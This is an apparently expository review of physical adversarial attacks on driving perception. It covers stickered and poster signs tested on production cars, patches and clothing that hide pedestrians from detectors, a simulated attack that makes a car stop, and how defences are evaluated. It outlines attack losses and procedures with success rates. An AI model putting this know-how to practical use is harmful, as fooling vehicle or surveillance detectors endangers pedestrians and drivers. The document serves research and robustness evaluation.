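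Chen and colleagues therefore average the loss over all the proposed regions as well as over many simulated views. Between the two stages, the detector discards overlapping regions, and gradients can't pass through this operation. So they treat the remaining regions as fixed, compute the gradient through the second stage only, and rerun the first stage before the next step of the attack. They acknowledge that this is an approximation but found it good enough.

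The researchers chose "person" and "sports ball" as targets from the 80 kinds of everyday object the detector had learned, because both are fairly close to a Stop sign in size and shape. Other targets might need changes so large that the sign would no longer look like a Stop sign. They altered only the red area so that people could still read the white lettering. They report that the printed signs consistently fooled Faster R-CNN in drive-by tests.

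Lu and colleagues had already made a printed sign that Faster R-CNN failed to detect, but Chen and colleagues considered it weak evidence. The changes were very large, and the sign contrasted so little with its background that people would also have had trouble seeing it.

Lu and colleagues were right about the signs they tested, and their reasons for expecting detectors to be harder to fool seem sound. But their result doesn't show that detectors resist attacks designed for them. However, both successful replies used the attacked detector's weights.

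### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the first tests on a production system. The researchers computed adversarial signs using networks whose weights they had, and report that the signs also fooled a real car's sign-recognition system in drive-by tests. This shows that such transfer can happen, but not how common it is.

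Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a much broader test on four borrowed or rented 2023 and 2024 car models, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The four come from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They don't say which result belongs to which car.

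Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks, which are meant to stop the car from registering a real sign. They used three earlier attacks that had worked on networks other than the one they were computed for: the attack in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), the attack Jia, Lu and colleagues published in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), and RP2. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. They computed each pattern against two surrogates, YOLO v5 and a version of Faster R-CNN.

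The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park, in sunshine and at 5 mph. Each car drove past each sign three times, and an attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. One car recognised only Stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. These five pairings of car and sign type, tested with three attacks and two surrogate models, gave 30 combinations.

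The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 cases and succeeded every time in the other two. Both successes involved Stop signs on the car the paper calls C2, the only one that recognised both kinds of sign. One came from RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other from the *Seeing isn't Believing* attack computed on YOLO v5. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research networks in the original papers. Jia and colleagues had reported success against one unnamed commercial car, but their attack failed on all four cars in this test.

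These results don't show that commercial cars are safe from the attacks, because RP2 hid the Stop sign from C2 in all three runs. RP2 had transferred in only 18.9% of cases in its original tests, so for that sign, a car on sale was easier to fool than the research networks had been. Wang and colleagues can't say why, since they had no access to the system's design.

The test was also too small, at three runs per combination, to distinguish an attack that always works from one that works most of the time. The low speed probably helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, so the cars on the roof had about six times as long to detect it as they would at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether an altered sign could make a car display a different sign, which the famous Stop sign classified as Speed Limit 45 would have to do.

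### What changes when a car stores a sign

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and drove past where it had been. In every run, those three cars responded as though the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking usually holds a detection for less than three seconds. Wang and colleagues call this longer storage "spatial memorization" because the system clears the sign when the car passes its location rather than after a set time.

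Researchers usually report the share of video frames in which an attack works. This can be badly misleading if the car stores the signs it detects. If an attack hides a sign in half of the frames, the car can still detect the sign in the other half and store it. An attack that makes a false sign appear may need only one brief detection to succeed.

Wang and colleagues put this into a simple model. They divide the approach into m stretches, each as long as the distance that the car covers in the time it needs to store a sign. If f(j) is the attack's success rate in stretch j, then

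hiding succeeds with probability f(1) × f(2) × … × f(m)

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − [1 − f(1)] × [1 − f(2)] × … × [1 − f(m)]

With five stretches and the same success rate in each, the results are:

| Success rate in each stretch | Hiding a real sign | Making a false sign appear |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 77% | Over 99.9% |

They then measured the three hiding attacks outdoors against the detectors they were computed for, at distances of up to 30 metres, and applied the model with typical road speeds:

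| Hiding attack, weights known | Average success per frame | Modelled success with storage |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost every time beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car could still detect the sign at 8 metres. The appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* had a success rate of 87.6% on a model whose weights the attacker knew, and 64.2% when the pattern had to transfer to other detectors.

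Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. It probably is not, because the pattern, light and camera are the same throughout. If successes tend to occur together, the calculated chances of hiding a sign, such as 6.6%, are probably too low. Hiding a sign in every stretch is still almost certainly harder than hiding it in one, because a single good view of the sign defeats the attack.

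Storage also can't explain all the failures on the car park roof, because all six attacks failed on a car that didn't store Stop signs at all. C2, the only car that any attack fooled, did store them. Poor transfer from the surrogates to the cars' own networks probably contributed to the failures too.

### Posters that cars take for signs

If appearing attacks are easier, they should do better on production cars, and the one recent test suggests that they do. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, which uses an image generator to produce pictures that look like street art or advertising but that detectors report as traffic signs. The attack leaves real signs untouched, so it doesn't fit the definition of an adversarial perturbation used so far, which requires an original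 sign to stay close to. It is more like the logos in *DARTS*.

Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters 60 cm square and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. On average, the detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames. A false 5 km/h limit sign worked in more than 96% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night. A false Stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night.

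The researchers also drove two production cars past the posters, with ten runs for each arrangement, and moved the cars away after each run to clear any stored signs. The cars displayed a false speed limit or a false "Children Crossing" warning in 97% of runs. All the runs took place on a sunny afternoon, and the paper names neither car. The test recorded only what the cars displayed. The evidence that a vehicle would act on a false sign comes from a simulator, where the car stopped for the false Stop sign in all ten runs.

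We can't compare the 97% directly with the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues found, because the cars, signs and methods differ. DiffSign may also be a better attack. On a set of research detectors, it produced a false Stop sign in 82.7% of simulated scenes, compared with 17.0% for the appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, which worked well only on the detector it was computed for. But the gap between the two commercial results is at least in the direction the storage model predicts.

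In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. People might well notice a DiffSign poster at the roadside, but they would have little reason to suspect its purpose.

### Has anyone done this on a public road?

Researchers staged all the attacks described here, mostly with their own signs and posters. Wang and colleagues review the earlier physical attacks on sign recognition and the press coverage they attracted, and mention no malicious use of one. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because their review covers research papers, not accident reports or police records, and a driver whose car missed a Stop sign with stickers on it might never find out why. It is unknown whether such an attack has ever caused harm on a public road.

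## How do attacks on pedestrian detection work in a whole street scene?

A detector finds the people in a street scene by scoring many candidate boxes, called proposals. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks, treats each proposal as a separate image-classification problem. A 1,024 by 512 pixel photograph contains about 69 billion possible boxes, so detectors score only a small selection, but many of these cover the same person.

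A filter called non-maximum suppression removes duplicate boxes. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes, so an attack on that box alone doesn't hide a pedestrian if other boxes above the detection threshold cover the same person. Suppose three boxes cover a pedestrian with confidences of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.75, and the system ignores anything below 0.5. If an attack lowers only the 0.92 box to 0.10, the filter keeps the 0.88 box and the system still reports a person. To hide the pedestrian, the attack has to push all three boxes below 0.5 or move them off the person.

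### Vanishing, relabelling and false objects

An attack can make a pedestrian vanish, give the pedestrian another label, or make the detector report an object that isn't there. Each outcome needs a different loss:

| Outcome | What the attack minimises | Boxes that must change |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian vanishes | The confidence for "person" in the boxes that cover the pedestrian | Every box above the threshold |
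| The pedestrian gets label t | The sum of −ln p(t) over those boxes, where p(t) is the probability of t | Every box above the threshold, and at least one must report t with high confidence |
| A false object of class t appears | −ln p(t) for a box where there is no such object | One |

Relabelling a pedestrian is harder than hiding one. Both require the attacker to lower every "person" score, but relabelling also requires raising the score of one particular label above the threshold. If an attacker in the example turned the 0.92 box into a "mailbox" with a confidence of 0.7 but left the 0.88 box alone, many detectors would report both a mailbox and a person, because they filter each class separately.

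Researchers have mostly studied hiding pedestrians from the detector rather than mislabeling them, probably partly for practical reasons. Much of the work concerns surveillance cameras, where an intruder wants to go undetected. On the road, a car would probably brake for a pedestrian labeled as a mailbox in its lane, but it has no reason to brake if the detector returns nothing.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) give a further reason in *AdvSerial*. They argue that attacks which change the label, the box and the confidence together depend on fine details of the pattern, which folds in clothing and changes of angle destroy. AdvReal, an earlier pattern that redirects the detector's attention, stopped working when they blended the seams between its repeated tiles. Their own pattern, which only suppresses the signs of a person, still worked after blending. But they had optimised it with blended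 seams, so the comparison is weak evidence that aiming for suppression rather than redirection made the difference.

Published success rates often combine different outcomes. In their physical tests, Huang and colleagues counted a detection as failed if the label was wrong, the confidence was 0.5 or less, or the IoU with the true box was 0.5 or less. A pedestrian labelled as something else therefore counted the same as one the detector missed entirely.

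### Wrong labels for every proposal

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked all the proposals at once. Their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), gives each proposal n a wrong label l'(n), picked at random, and lowers

sum over proposals n that still have the correct label of [z(n, l(n)) − z(n, l'(n))]

Here l(n) is the correct label and z(n, k) is the logit of class k for proposal n. The sum therefore adds up the logit gaps that the attack still has to close. The procedure is:

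1. Run the detector and list the proposals that still have the correct label.
2. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of the sum.
3. Scale the resulting change to a fixed size and add it to the image.
4. Repeat until no proposal has the correct label or the rounds run out.

DAG limits the number of rounds and does not fix an ε in advance. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives the limit as 150 rounds for detection and 200 for segmentation, where every pixel is a target.

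The attack leaves out proposals that already have a wrong label, so it doesn't keep changing the image to make them more wrong. Because all the proposals share one image, a change that helps with one may undo progress on another.

The two surveys disagree about whether DAG is targeted, and each is partly right. DAG gives each proposal its own target label, but Xie and colleagues only needed the final label to be wrong. An attacker could use the same method to hide a pedestrian by setting the target to "background" for every proposal that covers the person, or to relabel the pedestrian by setting it to "mailbox".

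Xie and colleagues used Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object, including people, plus a background class. They report that the perturbations transferred to networks with different training data or a different architecture, and even between detection and segmentation. The perturbations transferred best between networks of the same architecture, and adding several together often improved transfer.

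### One noise pattern for many streets

DAG computes a new perturbation for every image, which an attacker could hardly do against a moving car. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), Metzen, Kumar and colleagues looked for one noise pattern that would remove the pedestrians from any street image. They attacked FCN-8s, a segmentation network they had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from cities in and near Germany. They shrank the photographs to 1,024 by 512 pixels and used 19 classes.

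For each training image, they built the label map that they wanted the network to produce. Pixels that the network had labelled "person" took the label of the nearest pixel outside that class, so a pedestrian's legs might become "road" and the head "building". All other pixels kept the label that the network had given them. The attack then minimised

ω × (loss over pedestrian pixels) + (1 − ω) × (loss over all other pixels)

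The weight ω sets the importance of hiding people relative to leaving the other labels unchanged. Metzen and colleagues ran 60 steps of the basic iterative method, with a step size of 1/255 and the gradient averaged over 1,700 training images with pedestrians. To reduce overfitting, they repeated one 512 by 512 tile across the image. They also ignored any pixel that already had the desired label with a probability above 0.75, for much the same reason that DAG drops proposals it has already changed.

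They then added the finished pattern to 500 images that they had not used to compute it:

| ε (in steps of 255) | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 93% | 87% |

At ε = 10, people notice the noise only on closer inspection. These results use ω = 0.9999, which weights pedestrian pixels far more heavily than the others, a reasonable choice because pedestrians cover so little of a street scene. If they cover 1% of the pixels, equal weights would give the other pixels 99 times as much influence on the attack. With equal weights, the pattern hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels and left the predicted labels of 96% of the others unchanged.

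The 92% is a share of pedestrian pixels, so the remaining 8% could be a few scattered pixels on every pedestrian or a few pedestrians left whole. At ε = 10, the attack also changed about 14% of the labels in the rest of the scene, which would be roughly 70,000 pixels per image. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that the patchy result would probably look suspicious to a person who examined it. When they computed a separate perturbation for each image, they came close to hiding the pedestrians while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

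The pattern also worked on CamVid, another set of street images, with no further adjustment. It hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of all other pixels.

Transfer to a different network was less successful, but the evidence comes from another pattern, designed to produce one fixed street map whatever the image showed. On FCN-8s at ε = 10, 91% of the pixel labels matched that map. On PSPNet, a different segmentation network, the pattern lowered the overlap between the predictions and the correct labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the overlap with the attacker's map was only 9.5%. Targeted perturbations often transfer between classifiers in the same way, causing errors but not the intended ones. Metzen and colleagues don't report this test for the pattern that hides pedestrians.

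An attacker using a universal pattern does not need to know the scene in advance, but still has to add the pattern to the camera's data. Researchers still use the attack as a test case. For instance, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* that an alarm trained on images altered with FGSM recognises the attack poorly.

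### Printed patches

An attacker can fool a pedestrian detector with a printed pattern that a person carries, without altering the camera's data. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) optimised a square pattern to lower a YOLO detector's confidence that a person was present. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes how a person carrying the printed pattern went undetected. Later work on hiding people usually starts from this approach.

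A patch doesn't have to cover the object it hides. The same survey describes another patch that can lie anywhere in an image and makes the detector miss every object. It cut YOLO's mean average precision (mAP) from 65.70% to 0.02%. This score falls when a detector misses objects or draws false boxes. A patch in one corner can have this effect because a detector uses information from well outside each box.

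Huang and colleagues tested the original 2019 patch on later detectors. YOLO v2 missed 52.6% of the people wearing it, compared with 17.0% of those with a plain white patch. But YOLO v8n, v10n and v12n, small versions of detectors from 2023 to 2025, found 92% to 97% of the people wearing the 2019 patch.

The method has aged better than that particular pattern. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, compared it with their own attack, TriPatch, on INRIA, a set of photographs of pedestrians. They counted the detector's output on unaltered images as 100% mAP, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

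| Detector | mAP with the 2019 method | mAP with TriPatch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 5.66% | 0.89% |
| YOLO v5 | 13.39% | 6.19% |
| YOLO v8 | 16.24% | 7.42% |
| YOLO v9 | 15.78% | 6.95% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41% | 28.40% |

TriPatch's figures are for patches computed on the detector they attack. Yan and colleagues presumably recomputed the 2019 patch for each detector too. That would explain why it seems so much stronger here than in Huang and colleagues' test, which reused the pattern made for YOLO v2. The comparison includes no plain or random patch, so some of the drop may come from covering part of the body.

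TriPatch minimises three quantities at once: the average confidence of the "person" boxes, their overlap with the person's true position, and their overlap with each other. Yan and colleagues argue that earlier attacks failed when one part of the detector compensated for an error in another. It is unclear why minimising the third quantity would help. They say it makes boxes delete each other in the filter, but boxes that overlap less are more likely to survive the filter, which never deletes the most confident box in a group. Removing any of the three weakened the attack in their tests, so the third may work for another reason, perhaps because it also rewards lower confidence.

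Yan and colleagues say their attacker knows nothing about the detector, but the results in the table above don't test that case. Their results for other detectors are harder to interpret, because the text and the table headings differ on which detector each patch was computed on. According to the text, patches computed on YOLO detectors left Faster R-CNN with an mAP between 32% and 44%. According to the headings, these would be the scores of YOLO detectors attacked with a patch computed on Faster R-CNN.

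In the physical tests, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera and at angles of up to 30 degrees. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials for each combination and report high success rates, with the best results straight on at 1 to 1.5 metres. These distances are realistic for a camera in a doorway, but a car at 30 mph covers 1.5 metres in about a tenth of a second. The tests therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the patch would prevent a driver-assistance system from detecting someone early enough to avoid hitting them.

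### Clothing that works from one frame to the next

AdvSerial covers most of a person's clothing with a repeated pattern that is meant to hide them for many consecutive video frames. Huang and colleagues optimised the pattern on ordinary photographs and on three-dimensional models of moving people, rendered from many angles. They computed the loss over eight consecutive frames, with a larger penalty for a renewed detection the longer the person had stayed hidden. This favours patterns that hide someone continuously over ones that hide them intermittently.

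In simulated images, YOLO v2 missed 89.7% of the people who wore the pattern. The researchers then printed it on real clothes and filmed people wearing them with a surveillance camera, mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. They tested 525 images with YOLO v5n, the small detector they had used to compute the pattern. In 392 images (75%), the detector's confidence that a person was present fell below 50%. The average confidence was 39%, compared with 84% for ordinary clothes.

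The result depended heavily on what the person was doing. With ordinary clothes, the detector found the person every time. With the printed patterns, it found them at these rates:

| Movement | AdvReal (earlier pattern) | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 12% | 8% |
| Standing | 14% | 9% |
| Running | 42% | 16% |
| Turning round | 23% | 18% |
| Swinging the arms | 52% | 29% |
| Walking | 57% | 36% |

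Huang and colleagues attribute the higher detection rates for walking and arm-swinging to limb movement, which covers parts of the pattern and exposes the body's outline. That doesn't explain why running people were harder to detect than walking ones. The rates come from only ten videos, so differences between movements may partly reflect the people and places filmed.

The attacks' success also depended on the viewing angle. From a few angles behind the person, the patterns made for YOLO v2 and v3 almost never worked. In simulation, AdvSerial also became less effective when the camera pointed almost straight down, because the head and shoulders hid much of the pattern.

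Like the 2019 patch, AdvSerial worked less well on detectors it was not made for. When the pattern was computed on YOLO v2, YOLO v8n still detected 64% of people, YOLO v10n 67% and YOLO v12n 92%. The reported results for Faster R-CNN conflict. In one test, it missed 79% of people wearing a pattern computed on YOLO v2, but in another, patterns computed on YOLO detectors worked only 4% to 30% of the time. The 79% figure may actually be for a pattern computed on Faster R-CNN itself.

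### Two pedestrians and a false stop sign

None of these tests involved a vehicle that could brake. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested whether patterns on clothing could change what a simulated car does. They wanted the car to mistake pedestrians for a stop sign and halt, which means it would detect a sign that isn't there and might also miss the pedestrians.

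The experiments used CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and SimLingo, a driving agent that describes the scene in words and then steers and brakes accordingly. SimLingo was the only one of 27 available agents that reliably stopped at stop signs. Choosing an agent that reliably stops makes it possible for the attack to work, but the results apply only to that agent.

The pattern began as a picture of a red camellia, a flower with roughly the colour and shape of a stop sign. The researchers altered it to make YOLO v5 detect a stop sign, while penalising changes that made it look less like a flower. They used 1,517 simulated street images, none from the town where they later tested the car. YOLO v5 detected a stop sign in 32.6% of cases with the altered flower, compared with 0.7% with the unaltered one.

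The researchers first put the altered flower on a signpost, and the car stopped for it. The car also stopped when they enlarged a pedestrian until the flower on the shirt was the size of a real stop sign. On a pedestrian of normal size, the flower was too small, so they split it between two pedestrians. The left one stood slightly behind the right one so that the halves lined up from the car's camera.

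The researchers ran the test at a junction from which they had removed the stop sign. The pedestrians either stood on the pavement or walked towards the junction at about the speed of the car, which kept them in view for longer. The researchers ran each arrangement ten times and counted a run as a success only if the car stopped completely while the agent was reporting a stop sign.

A single pedestrian never made the car stop, whether standing or moving and whatever was on the shirt. These are the results for two pedestrians:

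| What they wore | Full stops, standing | Full stops, moving | Stop-sign reports per run, moving | Pedestrian reports per run, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shirts | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Altered flower, half each | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| Altered flower, left half only | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 18.2 | 2.6 |
| Altered flower, right half only | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 20.2 | 7.1 |
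| Plain flower, half each | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 23.0 | 0.9 |
| Plain flower, left half only | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 17.1 | 3.9 |
| Plain flower, right half only | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 19.8 | 8.7 |

Movement made a difference. If it had no effect, the probability of a gap as large as that between 5 stops and none would be about 3%, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that the moving pattern stayed in view long enough to slow the car before it reached the junction, which made a full stop more likely.

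The evidence that the adversarial changes mattered is much weaker. By the same test, a gap as large as 5 stops against 3 would arise by chance about two times in three if the altered and plain flowers worked equally well. The plain flower also produced slightly more stop-sign reports and fewer pedestrian reports, and the researchers acknowledge that it was effective by itself. Its chance resemblance to a stop sign may explain most of the result, even though the alterations made a large difference on YOLO v5.

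### When an error of the network becomes an error of the vehicle

The number of wrong outputs a network produces is a poor predictor of whether the car will brake, steer or speed up wrongly. In the flower experiment, the standing pair with the altered flower produced 25.8 stop-sign reports per run, more than the moving pair, yet the car never stopped. The agent also reported stop signs about six times per run when nobody was there, apparently because it associated junctions with stop signs.

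The effect of hiding a pedestrian depends partly on how the system handles successive frames. If a detector finds a walking person in 36% of frames and each frame is independent, the chance of missing that person in ten frames in a row is about 1%. For a person standing still, who is detected in 9% of frames, the chance is about 40%. The true chances are probably higher, because AdvSerial's loss is designed to encourage long runs of missed frames.

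Systems that follow people through a video use a tracker, which links the detections in successive frames. Huang and colleagues tested four, using a simulated camera 4.5 metres above a junction:

| Tracker | Tracking failures, ordinary clothes | Tracking failures, AdvSerial | Longest run of lost frames, ordinary clothes | Longest run of lost frames, AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSort | 8% | 57% | 10 | 74 |
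| ByteTrack | 8% | 89% | 8 | 47 |
| QDTrack | 15% | 29% | 13 | 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 5% | 6% | 6 | 8 |

DeepSort and ByteTrack depend on the detector for boxes, so they fail when it stops producing them. QDTrack also compares the appearance of many regions across frames, which seems to help. The attack barely affected SiamRPN++ because it doesn't use a person detector. It searches each frame for something that resembles the region it was given at the start, so another part of the system has to find the pedestrian first.

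Detectors that use several cameras are also vulnerable. Huang and colleagues used AdvSerial to attack Sparse4D-v3, which combines images from cameras around a car with information from earlier frames, on recordings from the nuScenes driving dataset. The reported attack success rate rose from 36% with no attack to 66%. An adversarial T-shirt from 2020 reached 65%, so AdvSerial's treatment of video hardly helped here. The detector's average precision fell less sharply, from 60% to 52%.

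Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and radar with radio waves, so a pattern printed on a shirt should hardly change the shape that either records. A car that uses these sensors to brake for any solid object in its path could therefore stop for a person its camera network missed. None of the printed patches described here was tested against such a system, and SimLingo uses only cameras.

Combining sensors inside a network doesn't guarantee this protection, because the network may still rely mainly on the camera. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe an earlier simulated attack on Transfuser, an agent that uses both cameras and lidar, in which a pattern on clothing was meant to make the car speed up and hit the pedestrian wearing it. They object that the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car, which made the pattern unusually large and steady in the camera's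 view. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as typical of pedestrians on the pavement, but the result still matters because cars most need to detect people standing in the road.

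## Can a classifier be made resistant, and how is that tested?

High accuracy under attack may only mean that the attack was weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that none does. Many published defences stopped the attacks of their day but failed against slightly modified versions of them.

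### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax formula:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + exp(z(2)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network with a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
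3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Defensive distillation trains a network on softened labels, which its designers hoped would keep it from fitting its training data too closely. The apparent protection came instead from lowering the softmax temperature from T = 100 to T = 1 after training. Softmax divides the logits by T, so the network has to learn logits about 100 times as large as usual to give confident answers at T = 100, and at T = 1 they are no longer scaled down. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

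Suppose distillation raises the toy Stop sign's logits from 5, 3 and 1 to 500, 300 and 100. The probability of Yield is then about 10^-87, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the loss weights each wrong class by its probability, so the gradient is zero too, and an attack that follows it leaves the image unchanged. But the decision boundary hasn't moved, because the logit gap is 100 times as large and also closes 100 times as fast when the pixels change.

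An attack that uses the logits directly avoids the problem. Carlini and Wagner's attacks minimise the logit gap, and they produced the chosen label on every distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and image tested. Older attacks needed only small changes to succeed. One of these is JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner modified it, mainly by dividing the logits by T before softmax, and its success rate on distilled MNIST networks rose from 0.45% to 96.4%.

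Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. It may have helped slightly more on CIFAR-10, where the average L2 size of the perturbation that reached a random target class rose from 0.33 to 0.60. But a perturbation of 0.60, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by less than 3 steps out of 255.

Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking: the gradient becomes useless to the attacker, but the adversarial images are still there.

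### The 2018 re-test

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no proof. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, which arose in three ways.

Some defences include an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can apply the rounding in the forward pass and skip it in the backward pass. This works because the rounded image is close to the original, so the gradient at the rounded image is a good enough guide. Athalye and colleagues call the technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

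Other defences transform the image or the network at random, so each backward pass gives a different gradient. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, just as attacks on printed signs average over many views. A third group first runs the image through a long optimisation loop, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

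With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences and to 5% and 9% for two more. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. These figures are for the defences alone, though some of the designers had also proposed combining theirs with training on attacked images.

The two defences that didn't mask gradients both trained on attacked images. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of about 8/255. The other reused attacks computed on an earlier network and added only single-step attacks on the network being trained. It kept 15% accuracy at half that limit.

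The paper also lists five warning signs of masked gradients:

- a one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one;
- a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images;
- random sampling within the limit finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

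The last warning sign appeared in two of the road-sign studies described earlier, but in Tadessa and colleagues' test the small step size alone could explain it. These warning signs show that something is wrong with a test, but the tester still has to find the cause.

A defence that shows none of the five signs may still obfuscate gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

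### AutoAttack

A good attack has many settings, and researchers testing their own defence have little incentive to search for the most damaging ones. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore put together AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

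| Attack | What it does | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss for the correct label | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD | Closes a rescaled logit gap to a chosen wrong label | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong label | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the network's scores | Up to 5,000 queries |

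APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

The rescaled gap in the second attack deals with the weakness that distillation exposed. In its untargeted form, the loss is

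−[z(y) − highest other logit] / [highest logit − third-highest logit]

For the toy logits 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, so large logits don't make the gradient vanish. The formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs four. A pedestrian-or-background classifier has only two, so this part of the test needs a different loss.

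Changing the loss mattered more than automating the step size. Across 43 networks, the best single setting of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%. APGD, which automates the step size, reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the rescaled gap as the loss.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the other three attacks in AutoAttack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

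AutoAttack became the standard partly because a public leaderboard uses it, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe in *RobustBench*. To exclude networks with masked gradients, the leaderboard accepts only those that generally have useful gradients, give the same output each time for the same input and contain no optimisation loop. Around late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed four published CIFAR-10 defences with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%.

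Even AutoAttack can miss adversarial images, as Scionis and colleagues showed by combining attacks, so every robust accuracy figure on the *RobustBench* leaderboard is an upper bound. *RobustBench* also accepts attacks designed for a particular defence.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up better than any other defence. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST digits in 2014, training a network on a mixture of ordinary images and images attacked with FGSM. The error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The attacks in this test also used FGSM, so the result doesn't show how the network would have done against an attack with many steps.

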